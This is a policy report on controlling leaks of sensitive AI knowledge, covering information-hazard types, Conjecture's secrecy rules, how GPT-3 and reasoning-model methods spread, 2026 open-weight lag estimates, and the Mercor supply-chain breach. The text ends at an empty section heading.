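# Controlling leaks of sensitive AI knowledge when organisations share it

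## What counts as sensitive AI knowledge, and how sharing it can do harm

Knowledge of how to build, run, test or break advanced AI systems is sensitive if it could do harm when it reaches the wrong people. The companies that develop these systems hold most of it, and they routinely share parts of it with customers, outside evaluators, governments, contractors who prepare training data, and occasionally competitors. Each transfer adds people and machines from which the knowledge can leak. The problem for developers and governments is to limit those leaks without giving up the transfers worth making.

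Much of the vocabulary comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes falsehoods, however damaging. Calling a piece of knowledge an information hazard doesn't settle whether to share it, because the risk may be worth taking.

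### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form in which the information is conveyed, and four of these forms recur when AI developers share what they know. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The clearest example in AI is a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

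An idea hazard is an idea that can do harm even without such detail. A general idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes it is enough to learn that something can be done at all, as with the nuclear bomb. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are an AI example. The head of the AI company Anthropic recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that OpenAI built them first and other developers followed.

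Attention hazards are less intuitive, because the information is already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm, or just to get ahead, has a huge number of options, and a hint about which ones are promising saves a great deal of searching. For example, Conjecture, a start-up working on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend), has an internal policy on information hazards that covers leaked code and leaked techniques for training neural networks faster. The policy also forbids staff to let outsiders know that the company uses, or is even interested in using, a published speed-up. Researchers have thousands of published techniques to choose from, and such a disclosure would show them which one a capable team has picked.

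The last of the four is the template hazard, in which a competitor imitates a working example, such as a process, an organisational structure or the way a product fits together. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its tool for writing software, but not the weights of the underlying model. Some of the tool's abilities come from its "harness", the software that surrounds the model and directs its use of other programs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, pointed out that a competitor could study the harness and improve its own products. The code is also a data hazard, but its value to a rival firm probably lies more in the design it reveals than in the particular lines.

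Concealing an idea can itself create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. Conjecture therefore tells its staff to take care when they make a previously open project secret.

Bostrom distinguishes a competitiveness hazard, where a rival's gain weakens the holder's position, from a development hazard, where a technology lends itself to accidents or abuse whoever has it. A leaked training method may pose both, because its owner loses a commercial lead and more people may gain a dangerous ability. Only the development hazard is clearly a public concern, but a company can easily present its commercial worries as concerns about public safety.

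Bostrom raised the possibility that a country's own progress in weapons technology could be a source of harm if it can keep secret only about one generation of technology beyond its enemy's level. Inventing new generations faster would not extend its lead, because each discovery would soon leak, and both sides would get more destructive weapons sooner. If the same is true of AI, a developer that cannot keep its methods secret also speeds up its competitors when it makes faster progress.

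### What organisations pass on

Model weights are the most immediately useful thing to receive. A recipient with suitable hardware can run the model at once and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) without a research programme.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND say that such an insight gives its recipient a "generative advantage", meaning that the recipient can apply it to one generation of models after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained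 from then on far more usable. A thief needs compute, data and engineers to exploit an insight, but one who has none of these can still sell it to somebody who does.

One way to value an insight is by the computing power it saves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Better methods therefore raised effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, roughly threefold a year. A developer a full year behind on methods would need about three times the computing power to match a rival, and acquiring everything it had missed would save about two-thirds of that. A single leak would rarely include so much, but the size of a secret is a poor guide to its value. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that "there are $100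 million secrets that are a few lines of code".

Training data and the instructions to contractors on what to write and how to grade answers are harder to classify. The RAND paper does not count a raw dataset as an insight, though it does count new ways of cleaning, selecting or generating data. Even so, a recipient can train a model directly on a raw dataset. In a narrow field this may take little data, since a small, carefully chosen dataset can make a model much more reliable there. The instructions show which abilities the developer is trying to build and what it regards as a good answer.

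Developers also share tests of what a model can do, and the results. A recipient can use these tests to check its own models for dangerous abilities, which is mostly beneficial. Elicitation methods are riskier to share because they bring out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but treats methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially too sensitive to share. Sharing results can also create an idea hazard, because a high score on a hard task is evidence that the task is possible.

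A vulnerability report describes a weakness in a system or its safeguards, so it can help readers exploit the weakness as well as fix it. Risk models, which are structured accounts of how an AI system could lead to harm, present much the same problem. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the higher-level lessons widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies.

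The last kind is tacit know-how, which experienced staff have learned from practice and never written down. A recipient acquires it mainly by hiring. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence of "learning by hiring" among firms that recruited engineers from knowledge-rich employers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had itself recruited mainly from Google Brain. The law permits much of this transfer. A note in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that trade secret protection does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, so an engineer may take these to a competitor.

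### Leakage, publication and independent discovery

Leakage occurs when knowledge reaches someone its holder did not intend to have it. Claude Code leaked by accident when a packaging error put about 500,000 lines of readable code on a public software registry. Anthropic soon withdrew the package, but according to *Inside Claude Code*, users had already made more than 40,000 copies.

Theft is the more familiar route. In January 2026 a US federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than 2,000 confidential documents. They included material on Google's AI chips and on the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) reports the defence's argument that the documents could not be trade secrets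 because thousands of employees had access to them. The jury rejected that argument, but such wide access does suggest that the documents were exposed.

Sensitive AI knowledge can be stolen by recording conversations as well as by taking files. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in one of the company's conference rooms. OpenAI said it had no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, the Associated Press reported in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The charge remains an allegation, and the complaint does not specify what the engineer meant to do with any recordings. Still, hiding a recorder in a meeting room makes sense only for someone who thinks the conversations there are valuable.

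Sensitive knowledge can leak by inference, without anyone making a mistake or committing a crime. Outsiders can sometimes work out part of a model's architecture from its published scores, outputs and response speed. Partners in a joint project have even more information to work from. For example, *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order in which an institution runs its computing jobs as a channel that can reveal its research strategy.

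Publication differs from all of this because the holder chooses to release the knowledge to everyone, as when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model). In authorised sharing, the holder chooses particular recipients, usually under conditions, and leakage begins when one of them passes the knowledge on or loses it. In independent discovery, somebody else finds the same thing without receiving it from the holder. The prospect of independent discovery limits an insight's shelf life, or how long it stays valuable, and therefore how much protection it merits.

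In practice, inference and independent discovery overlap. A developer might see a rival's new kind of model, conclude that the approach works, and spend a year finding out how. It would then have relied on both the rival's example and its own research. A competitor's catching up is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

### The arithmetic of a shared secret

Conjecture justifies its policy with a calculation. If *n* people each keep a secret with probability *p*, independently of one another, the probability that all of them keep it is *pⁿ*. The company calculates this for 30 people, but the formula also applies to a team of five, or to three organisations of 30 people each that share one secret.

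| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 5 keep it | All 30 keep it | All 90 keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 40% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% | under 0.01% |

If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, an organisation that shares it with two partners of its own size makes a leak more likely than not. To restore the original 74% chance of keeping the secret, each of the 90 people across the three organisations would have to cut their chance of leaking it from 1% to about a third of 1%.

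These figures are calculated from assumed reliability rates. Conjecture gives no evidence for any of its three rates and does not say what period they cover, although it recognises that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If 99% is each person's rate for a single year, the chance that 30 people all stay silent for two years is 55%.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The policy lists circumstances that make people more likely to talk, including a main project that is secret, a secret that drags on for a long time, frightening work, and trusted friends outside the circle. Several of these affect a whole team together. Suppose each person is 99.9% reliable in the half of cases when conditions are calm, and 98.1% reliable in the other half, when the team is under strain. Average reliability is still 99%, but the chance that all 90 people keep the secret rises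 from 40% to about 55%, because leaks are concentrated in the bad cases. Under strain, the chance is only 18%. The simple formula therefore overstates the danger on average but understates it when the team is under strain.

Shared computer systems have the opposite effect. In the Claude Code release, one error exposed everything, regardless of how many employees could keep a secret. If each of the three organisations has a 5% chance of a comparable failure, the 40% falls to 35%.

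A leak does this kind of harm only if it reaches someone able to use it. If only one leak in ten does so, the chance that 90 people who are each 99% reliable cause no harmful leak is 91%, rather than 40%. The fraction must vary with the kind of knowledge. It will be high for weights that run on ordinary hardware and low for a method that helps only in very large training runs. It may also grow over time as recipients copy or sell the material, which is why Conjecture aims to keep hazardous information from everyone, not just those who could act on it today. The 40% is not a forecast, but sharing the knowledge with more people raises the risk under any of these assumptions.

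Conjecture tries to limit how many people know sensitive information. Staff label each project secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the individuals who know about it, a private one may be shared within named groups, and a public one is open to anybody. An "appointed infohazard coordinator" sees every secret and private project and settles doubtful cases. Anyone may ask for a new project to start as secret, and the coordinator must give reasons for refusing. Moving a project from secret to private requires the agreement of all its members and the coordinator. Publishing it requires the consent of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The rules are meant to prevent careless talk, and Conjecture does not claim that they would stop a spy.

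### Controls, and the reasons for sharing anyway

There are three kinds of measures against leakage. Information security protects knowledge where people store, send or discuss it, through measures such as encryption, monitoring and searches of meeting rooms. Access limits reduce the number of people who hold the knowledge, often through compartmentalisation, which gives each person or partner only the part their work needs. Classification means labelling information by the harm its disclosure would do and attaching handling rules to each label. Conjecture's scheme combines a simple classification with strict access limits.

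All of these slow work down, including safety research. Conjecture acknowledges in its policy that researchers do better when they can put questions to many people, that managers need to know what their teams are doing, and that groups duplicate each other's projects when they don't know about them. The case for sharing between organisations is at least as strong, because a company that discovers an attack on its models can warn others that face the same attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated body for exchanging such warnings. Some developers have already promised to share information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment by G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, to share threat intelligence with industry partners and more detailed information with its government. But fear of liability discourages such sharing.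 According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a company without legal protection may have good reason to suppress information that would make everyone better aware of a risk.

Bostrom, who catalogued the dangers of true information, thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. Policies that restrict information have often served special interests, and people gain status from having access to secrets. AI developers face the same temptation, and can use an exception for hazardous findings to withhold whatever is awkward. To reduce this risk, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a review committee for each restriction, made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and at least one outside expert. The committee can keep the finding secret, but it must leave a record of its decision that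 others can audit.

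## How GPT-3's methods and reasoning models spread to other developers

The harm from a leak depends partly on how much sooner it lets someone else build the same thing. The spread of large language models after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and of reasoning models after it released o1 in September 2024, gives some idea of the size of this effect. No one has shown that stolen files played a part in either case. Both show how quickly other developers follow a leader using what it publishes or reveals by launching a product. A leak matters only to the extent that it lets them follow even sooner.

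### What GPT-3's followers lacked

Ben Cottier traced how GPT-3's abilities spread in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which he researched mostly between April and August 2022. He did case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, using public material and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. He looked for four ways a developer could get such a model: its maker publishes it, another developer replicates it from scratch, someone slightly improves an existing method, or two developers find the same thing independently. He left out leaks and espionage because he saw no sign that they had mattered so far.

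DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. It did not publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021, so anyone judging by publication dates would have thought DeepMind was 19 months behind instead of seven. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Its accuracy averaged about 2% below GPT-3's on the 14 tests for which both had scores. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded.

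DeepMind was quick because it, like Google's own AI laboratories, already had the engineers, data and computing power. According to Cottier, both lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and that making them larger brought such predictable benefits. His best guess, in the companion piece *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. He could not tell whether the push came from the paper, inside information or the excitement on Twitter once people began showing what the model could do. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told him that the Gopher team had started scaling up before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". For the best-equipped followers, then, the sensitive knowledge was an idea hazard, which OpenAI disclosed by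 showing that the model worked.

Cottier ranks publicity first among the factors that made GPT-3-like models easier to build or more likely to be built, followed by sponsored computing power and then open tools for large-scale training.

For poorer developers, the main obstacle was the cost of computing power. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's computing cost $49 million in total, including failed and preliminary runs, and that OPT-175B's cost $6 million two years later, partly because of newer chips. Expertise was the next obstacle because few people had trained models of this size, even though salaries came to only about a sixteenth of the computing bill in a typical project. A larger computing budget could make up for some missing expertise. Cottier estimates that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 on a computing budget of $2 million, but that about four people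 with two years' relevant experience between them could have done it on $10 million, since they could afford to make mistakes. Some developers found sponsors. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free computing power, and French research agencies provided €3 million for BLOOM, an open model similar in size to GPT-3.

Individually, the technical details OpenAI published were of fairly little value to other developers. Cottier estimates that disclosing all of a model's training settings saves a replicator about 8% of the computing cost. EleutherAI saved perhaps a month by copying GPT-3's settings. The lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks, and the lack of a ready-made dataset delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks.

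Tools spread further than any one of these details. Several of the projects, including those at Meta and EleutherAI, built on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's published code for training very large models. A student who had replicated GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, told the researcher Toby Shevlane that with this code and enough money a high-school student could do the same. OpenAI had kept its own training software private, but Nvidia's researchers developed an alternative that everybody could then use. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which each developer that publishes a missing piece makes the closed model easier for others to replicate, whatever its original developer does.

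These numbers are one person's judgements, and Cottier warns that many of them could be wrong by a large factor. His estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts expected is a weighted average of three guesses (25, two and 12 months), the last of which rests on an offhand remark by a single researcher. He also estimates that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have discovered either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind them in about six months, with an interval of one to 18 months. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-3 arriving 11 months early, although the intervals overlap. The six-month estimate is still the closest the study comes to measuring how long others would take to rediscover withheld knowledge.

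### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Buck, a safety researcher outside the companies, points out in *How useful is the information you get* that the project, then known as Q*, existed by November 2023, so OpenAI kept it secret for at least ten months. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the technique.

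DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each open-weight model's release date with the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a composite index of tests. For R1 the gap was 130 days, counted from the launch of o1's first version.

By then, OpenAI had disclosed in its announcement of o1 that it had used reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning at large scale, and that scores rose both with more of this training and when the model spent longer reasoning. It withheld the algorithm and the training problems, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Other developers could infer that the approach worked and was worth a large investment, but not how to carry it out. DeepSeek reported that it tried and abandoned two approaches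 that were popular guesses at the time: grading each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps.

DeepSeek used its own algorithm, which it had published in February 2024. The model writes a batch of answers to one question, and training favours those that score above the batch's average. For R1, much of the score came from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was right or a program passed its tests. DeepSeek therefore had an important part of the method seven months before o1 came out. The public record doesn't show whether, without OpenAI's example, DeepSeek would have applied it to long reasoning on that scale and in that winter.

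Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this kind of episode to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others know it can be done and put a lot of effort into doing it too, as several did after o1. Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Publicity may even have led DeepSeek to work on language models. One unnamed source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* thinks the company would probably be building self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared.

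DeepSeek then published R1's weights and a description of its training, and the remaining secrecy about the basic recipe lost most of its value.

OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek was four months if counted from the release of o1, but at least 14 if counted from the existence of Q*. Secrecy before the launch accounts for most of the longer figure. A leak in November 2023 would have brought R1 forward by ten months at most. DeepSeek trained R1 on top of V3, a strong general model that it released only in December 2024, and the secret would have been less useful to DeepSeek before it had that model.

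### The value of a leaked method in months

If a method reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor *k*, and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the method is worth 12 × log *k* ÷ log *g* months of progress.

Cottier gives a suitable *k*. In 2022 DeepMind published the Hoffmann scaling laws, often called the Chinchilla laws after the model it trained with them. They give the best balance between model size and the amount of training text, and they cut the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third.

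The choice of *g* affects how many months of progress a saving represents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power required halves every eight months, counting only improvements in method. At that rate, a threefold saving equals about 13 months of progress. But developers also buy more and better chips each year. If improvements in method and chip purchases together raise effective compute fifteenfold a year, the same saving equals only about five months.

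A more recent estimate points to the lower figure. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that leading US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. That implies growth of about thirteenfold a year, and again makes a threefold saving worth about five months. The 13-month figure fits a follower that cannot get more hardware, while five months is closer for one whose hardware grows as fast as the leader's.

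Independent discovery also limits how much a follower gains from a leak. If the follower would have found the method within six months anyway, the leak cannot advance it by more than six months, however large the saving.

| Assumed pace of progress | Value of a threefold saving | Most a leak can gain if rediscovery takes 6 months | Most a leak can gain if rediscovery takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
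| Better methods only, halving every 8 months | 13 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Methods and hardware, fifteenfold a year | 5 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Rate implied by the Institute for Progress | 5 months | 5 months | 2 months |

The gain also depends on which ability the follower wants to reach. In the last row, where rediscovery takes six months, the leak lets the follower reach an ability that needs three times its present effective compute about five months sooner. The leak doesn't speed up an ability that needs 16 times as much, which takes about eight months to reach, because the follower would have the method by then even without it.

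The scaling laws show how little a leak can be worth to its recipient. Buck reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before DeepMind published, so a leak to either company would have gained it nothing. A leak to a developer that had not found them would have saved it two-thirds of its computing bill until it would have learned them anyway.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that one insight helps the follower find the next, which would make the gain last longer. It also values one method at a time, while someone who steals a set of research notes may get dozens. As a rough estimate of the value of everything an insider knows, Buck guesses that working at a leading AI company would tell him about as much as seeing what he will know two and a half months from now. The company employees he asked gave a similar median. But he was asking what would help him make AI safer,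 and he already hears a good deal of gossip. A rival's engineers might gain more, since they would start with less knowledge and look for different things.

### How far behind the followers were in 2026

In 2026 the strongest publicly available models came from American companies, which did not release the models' weights. Many of their closest followers were Chinese companies that released theirs. Estimates of the gap between the two groups range from two to ten months.

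The shortest estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones come from general tests. On 3 December 2026 Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its own index of general capability. The estimates are longer for computer security. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models for Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the preceding version, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also assessed GLM-5.2. A separate Epoch AI comparison covers American and Chinese models, open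 or closed, since 2023.

| Estimate | Follower | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
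| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 contradict the conclusion one might draw from Raschka's and Barry's figures, that open-weight models are weaker at cyber work than at other things. The type of test seems to matter at least as much as the subject. On 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

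Part of the variation comes from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day as long as no better open-weight model appeared. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which may differ from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

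The shorter estimates may be too short for two reasons. First, developers can tune a model to well-known tests or accidentally train it on the answers. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Second, nearly every estimate counts from public release, although American companies test their models for months before launch. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese developers use that time to keep raising their scores. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason. The part of the lead that came before public release was much longer in the earlier cases of Gopher and Q*.

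These gaps show the lead that remains after followers have learned whatever they could, by any route, so they don't measure the effect of leakage. Estimating that effect requires knowing how far behind they would otherwise be. Based on computing power, the Institute for Progress puts this at the 13 months already mentioned. It estimates that distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models, wins back about half of that lead for Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This matches the Institute's rate, at which a fourfold increase is worth six and a half months. However, if Chinese developers get twice as much out of each chip through methods of their own, that alone would account for about three of those months. ChinaTalk finds this unlikely, because companies with more computing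 power can run more experiments and so should find more improvements.

### Whether secrecy preserves a lead

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have built models close to America's only because of their talent, their skill in getting round export controls and large-scale distillation. On this view the United States can keep its lead by closing the last two routes. The broader argument for secrecy about methods needs five premises:

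1. The leading developers know important things that their followers do not.
2. A follower that learned them could build comparable systems sooner.
3. Without a leak, it would take much longer to find them out.
4. The leaders can keep them secret and still sell AI.
5. The longer lead is worth what the secrecy costs.

Buck doubts that the leading developers have many important technical secrets at present. He argues that open-weight models are not far behind, even though their makers have less computing power and worse data, and that many secret methods would have produced a larger gap. He concedes that distillation makes the followers' own methods look better than they are. One commenter on his article believed that companies had kept many trade secrets from public research, but could not reconcile this with the small gap. Distillation may hide the difference, or the secrets may not matter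 much.

Even an important secret is of little use to someone who lacks the chips to exploit it. This is the usual argument for protecting computing power first, and Cottier makes it too, though he would still put some effort into limiting the spread of insights. The argument is strong for small developers but much weaker for large ones. In 2020, Google and DeepMind had the computing power and needed only the idea. A shortage of chips can also make a secret more attractive, since a method that needs a third of the computing power helps a follower as much as tripling its supply. Cottier expects secrecy about methods to become more important if computing power becomes a smaller obstacle.

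The objection is right that others will soon rediscover any single idea. But the six months he estimates for GPT-3 is about as long as the whole lead in most of the 2026 estimates, so a secret kept that long could still account for much of the lead. A leader that keeps finding new methods could also stay ahead indefinitely, even if others rediscovered each one after only six months. The objection is still a reason against expensive protection for old insights.

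Selling a product makes secrecy harder, because customers and rivals can see what it does. OpenAI could hide how it had trained o1, but launching the model revealed that the approach worked. OpenAI could have kept that secret longer only by delaying the launch. Cottier thinks that OpenAI's four-month delay in publishing its GPT-3 paper and DeepMind's nine-month delay for Gopher probably slowed the followers significantly. Buck expects competition to shorten such delays in the near term. He thinks a company could be far more secretive if it used AI to speed up its own research and drew well ahead.

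The value of a lead depends on how people use the time. In AISI's view, the lag in cyber abilities gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic claims more broadly that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer, so the argument can be used to justify any amount of secrecy.

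Diffusion also has benefits. AISI notes that users can run open-weight models on their own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change. Some safety research requires the weights. Buck thinks the most important thing outsiders are missing is how companies train their models to behave well and what goes wrong when they do. Secrecy about this does little to hold back a competitor and may even make the competitor's models more dangerous. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that distillation passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards. If a developer keeps its safety methods secret, those who copy its models' abilities this way have to work out the safeguards for themselves.

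## Contractors and AI service providers: the Mercor breach and the Dragos test

A developer that keeps a method out of its publications may still have to describe parts of it to its suppliers. Data contractors, which hire people to write and grade the examples that models learn from, need to know what the developer wants. Inference providers run models on their own computers for customers and receive whatever those customers type. In both cases the developer must rely on another company's security.

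### What a contractor's instructions reveal

After training a model on a large amount of general text, developers train it further on smaller collections of examples made for the purpose. Doctors, lawyers and programmers write answers for the model to imitate, choose the better of two answers, or set problems for it to solve. To get consistent work from them, the developer has to write down what it wants, in instructions, sets of tasks and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer).

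A rubric can come close to being the training method. A developer who wants a model to give better answers about tax law might write a rubric that awards four points for finding the right statute and three for noticing a missing fact, and deducts two for a confident guess. In reinforcement learning, another model can mark answers against this rubric. Anyone who obtains the rubric and the questions can train their own model in much the same way. For programming tasks, the automatic tests that a finished program must pass serve the same purpose.

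A set of tasks also shows where the developer is spending its money. If it orders 200 law tasks one month and 20,000 the next, it has probably found that they improve its model, and a competitor who learns of the order knows to investigate law tasks too. Revisions to the instructions can reveal the model's weaknesses. For example, a new rule against invented citations suggests that the model has been producing them.

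The contractor still sees only part of the method. It usually doesn't know which training algorithm the developer uses, how the developer mixes these examples with others, or whether the examples improved the model. The developer may not use everything the contractor delivers. A thief who copied the contractor's files would have the same difficulty telling which material was useful.

In 2025 two contractors exposed documents of this kind without being hacked. Business Insider reported in June that Scale AI, one of the largest data contractors, had kept thousands of pages of project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They included manuals, marked confidential, on the weaknesses of Google's Bard chatbot, and details of work for Meta and xAI. Scale AI then stopped its staff from sharing documents publicly from its systems. In July Business Insider found an openly accessible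 Surge AI spreadsheet listing the websites that workers could and could not use when preparing data for Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had not known about the list and that Surge AI had drawn it up.

Outsiders were able to read training instructions in both cases, though there is no public evidence that a competitor used them. Surge AI's spreadsheet also shows that contractors write sensitive documents of their own, and a developer cannot set handling rules for documents it doesn't know exist.

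### The Mercor breach

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits specialists to produce training data, and its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attack that reached it in March 2026 began with third-party software. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces it to the hacking group TeamPCP, which had earlier compromised Trivy, a program that checks other software for security flaws. That attack gave the group the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to many companies' AI models.

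TeamPCP used the credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python code. A computer that installed either version could send its passwords, cloud-account keys and database credentials to a server the attackers controlled. One version ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM itself. Both versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but programmers and automated systems download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month. At an even rate, that is about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many of those would have been of older, safe versions.

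Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside experts were investigating. It did not answer specific questions about what the attackers had taken.

The larger claims come from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that said it had Mercor's data and began auctioning it. Nolan found it unclear how the gang had obtained the data, although security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with the gang. Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes. According to the hackers and court filings, this consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The samples Lapsus$ published appeared to include messages from Slack (a workplace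 chat service), internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. A class action filed on 1 April alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and gave no public reason. OpenAI said it was investigating but continued its current projects. Anthropic made no public comment.

By 4 April, neither Mercor nor any of these clients had publicly confirmed that the attackers had obtained a client's training methods. Mercor had confirmed a breach, and the samples suggested that someone had copied internal messages. Anything further was inference. Mercor worked for several developers at once, so its systems could have held their criteria for selecting data, rules for labelling it, and hints of their wider training strategy. Meta's suspension is weak evidence that Meta lost such material,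 because a cautious client would stop sending files to any supplier that could not yet say what the attackers had taken.

The claimed size of the haul doesn't show whether clients' secrets were taken either. Source code, the user database and the recordings account for all four terabytes, but a thousand pages of instructions take up only a few megabytes and could easily be in the messages or the database.

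If the attackers did take such material, it would be worth more to a buyer because it came from several competitors. One developer's order for a certain kind of task might be a failed experiment, but if three developers placed similar orders and kept renewing them, a buyer could be fairly confident that the tasks helped. To learn as much from the developers themselves, an attacker would have to steal from each one separately, and each probably guards its systems more closely than the supplier does.

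LiteLLM remained a target. Microsoft (2026), describing a separate attack, explains that the library attracts attackers because it often runs as a gateway between a company's applications and its AI providers and can hold the keys for every provider. On 21 October another malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI. According to Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, the attacker got in with the help of a master key that someone had published by mistake in May and nobody had revoked. The maintainers had also loosened their checks on new releases that week to publish more often.

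### The Dragos test

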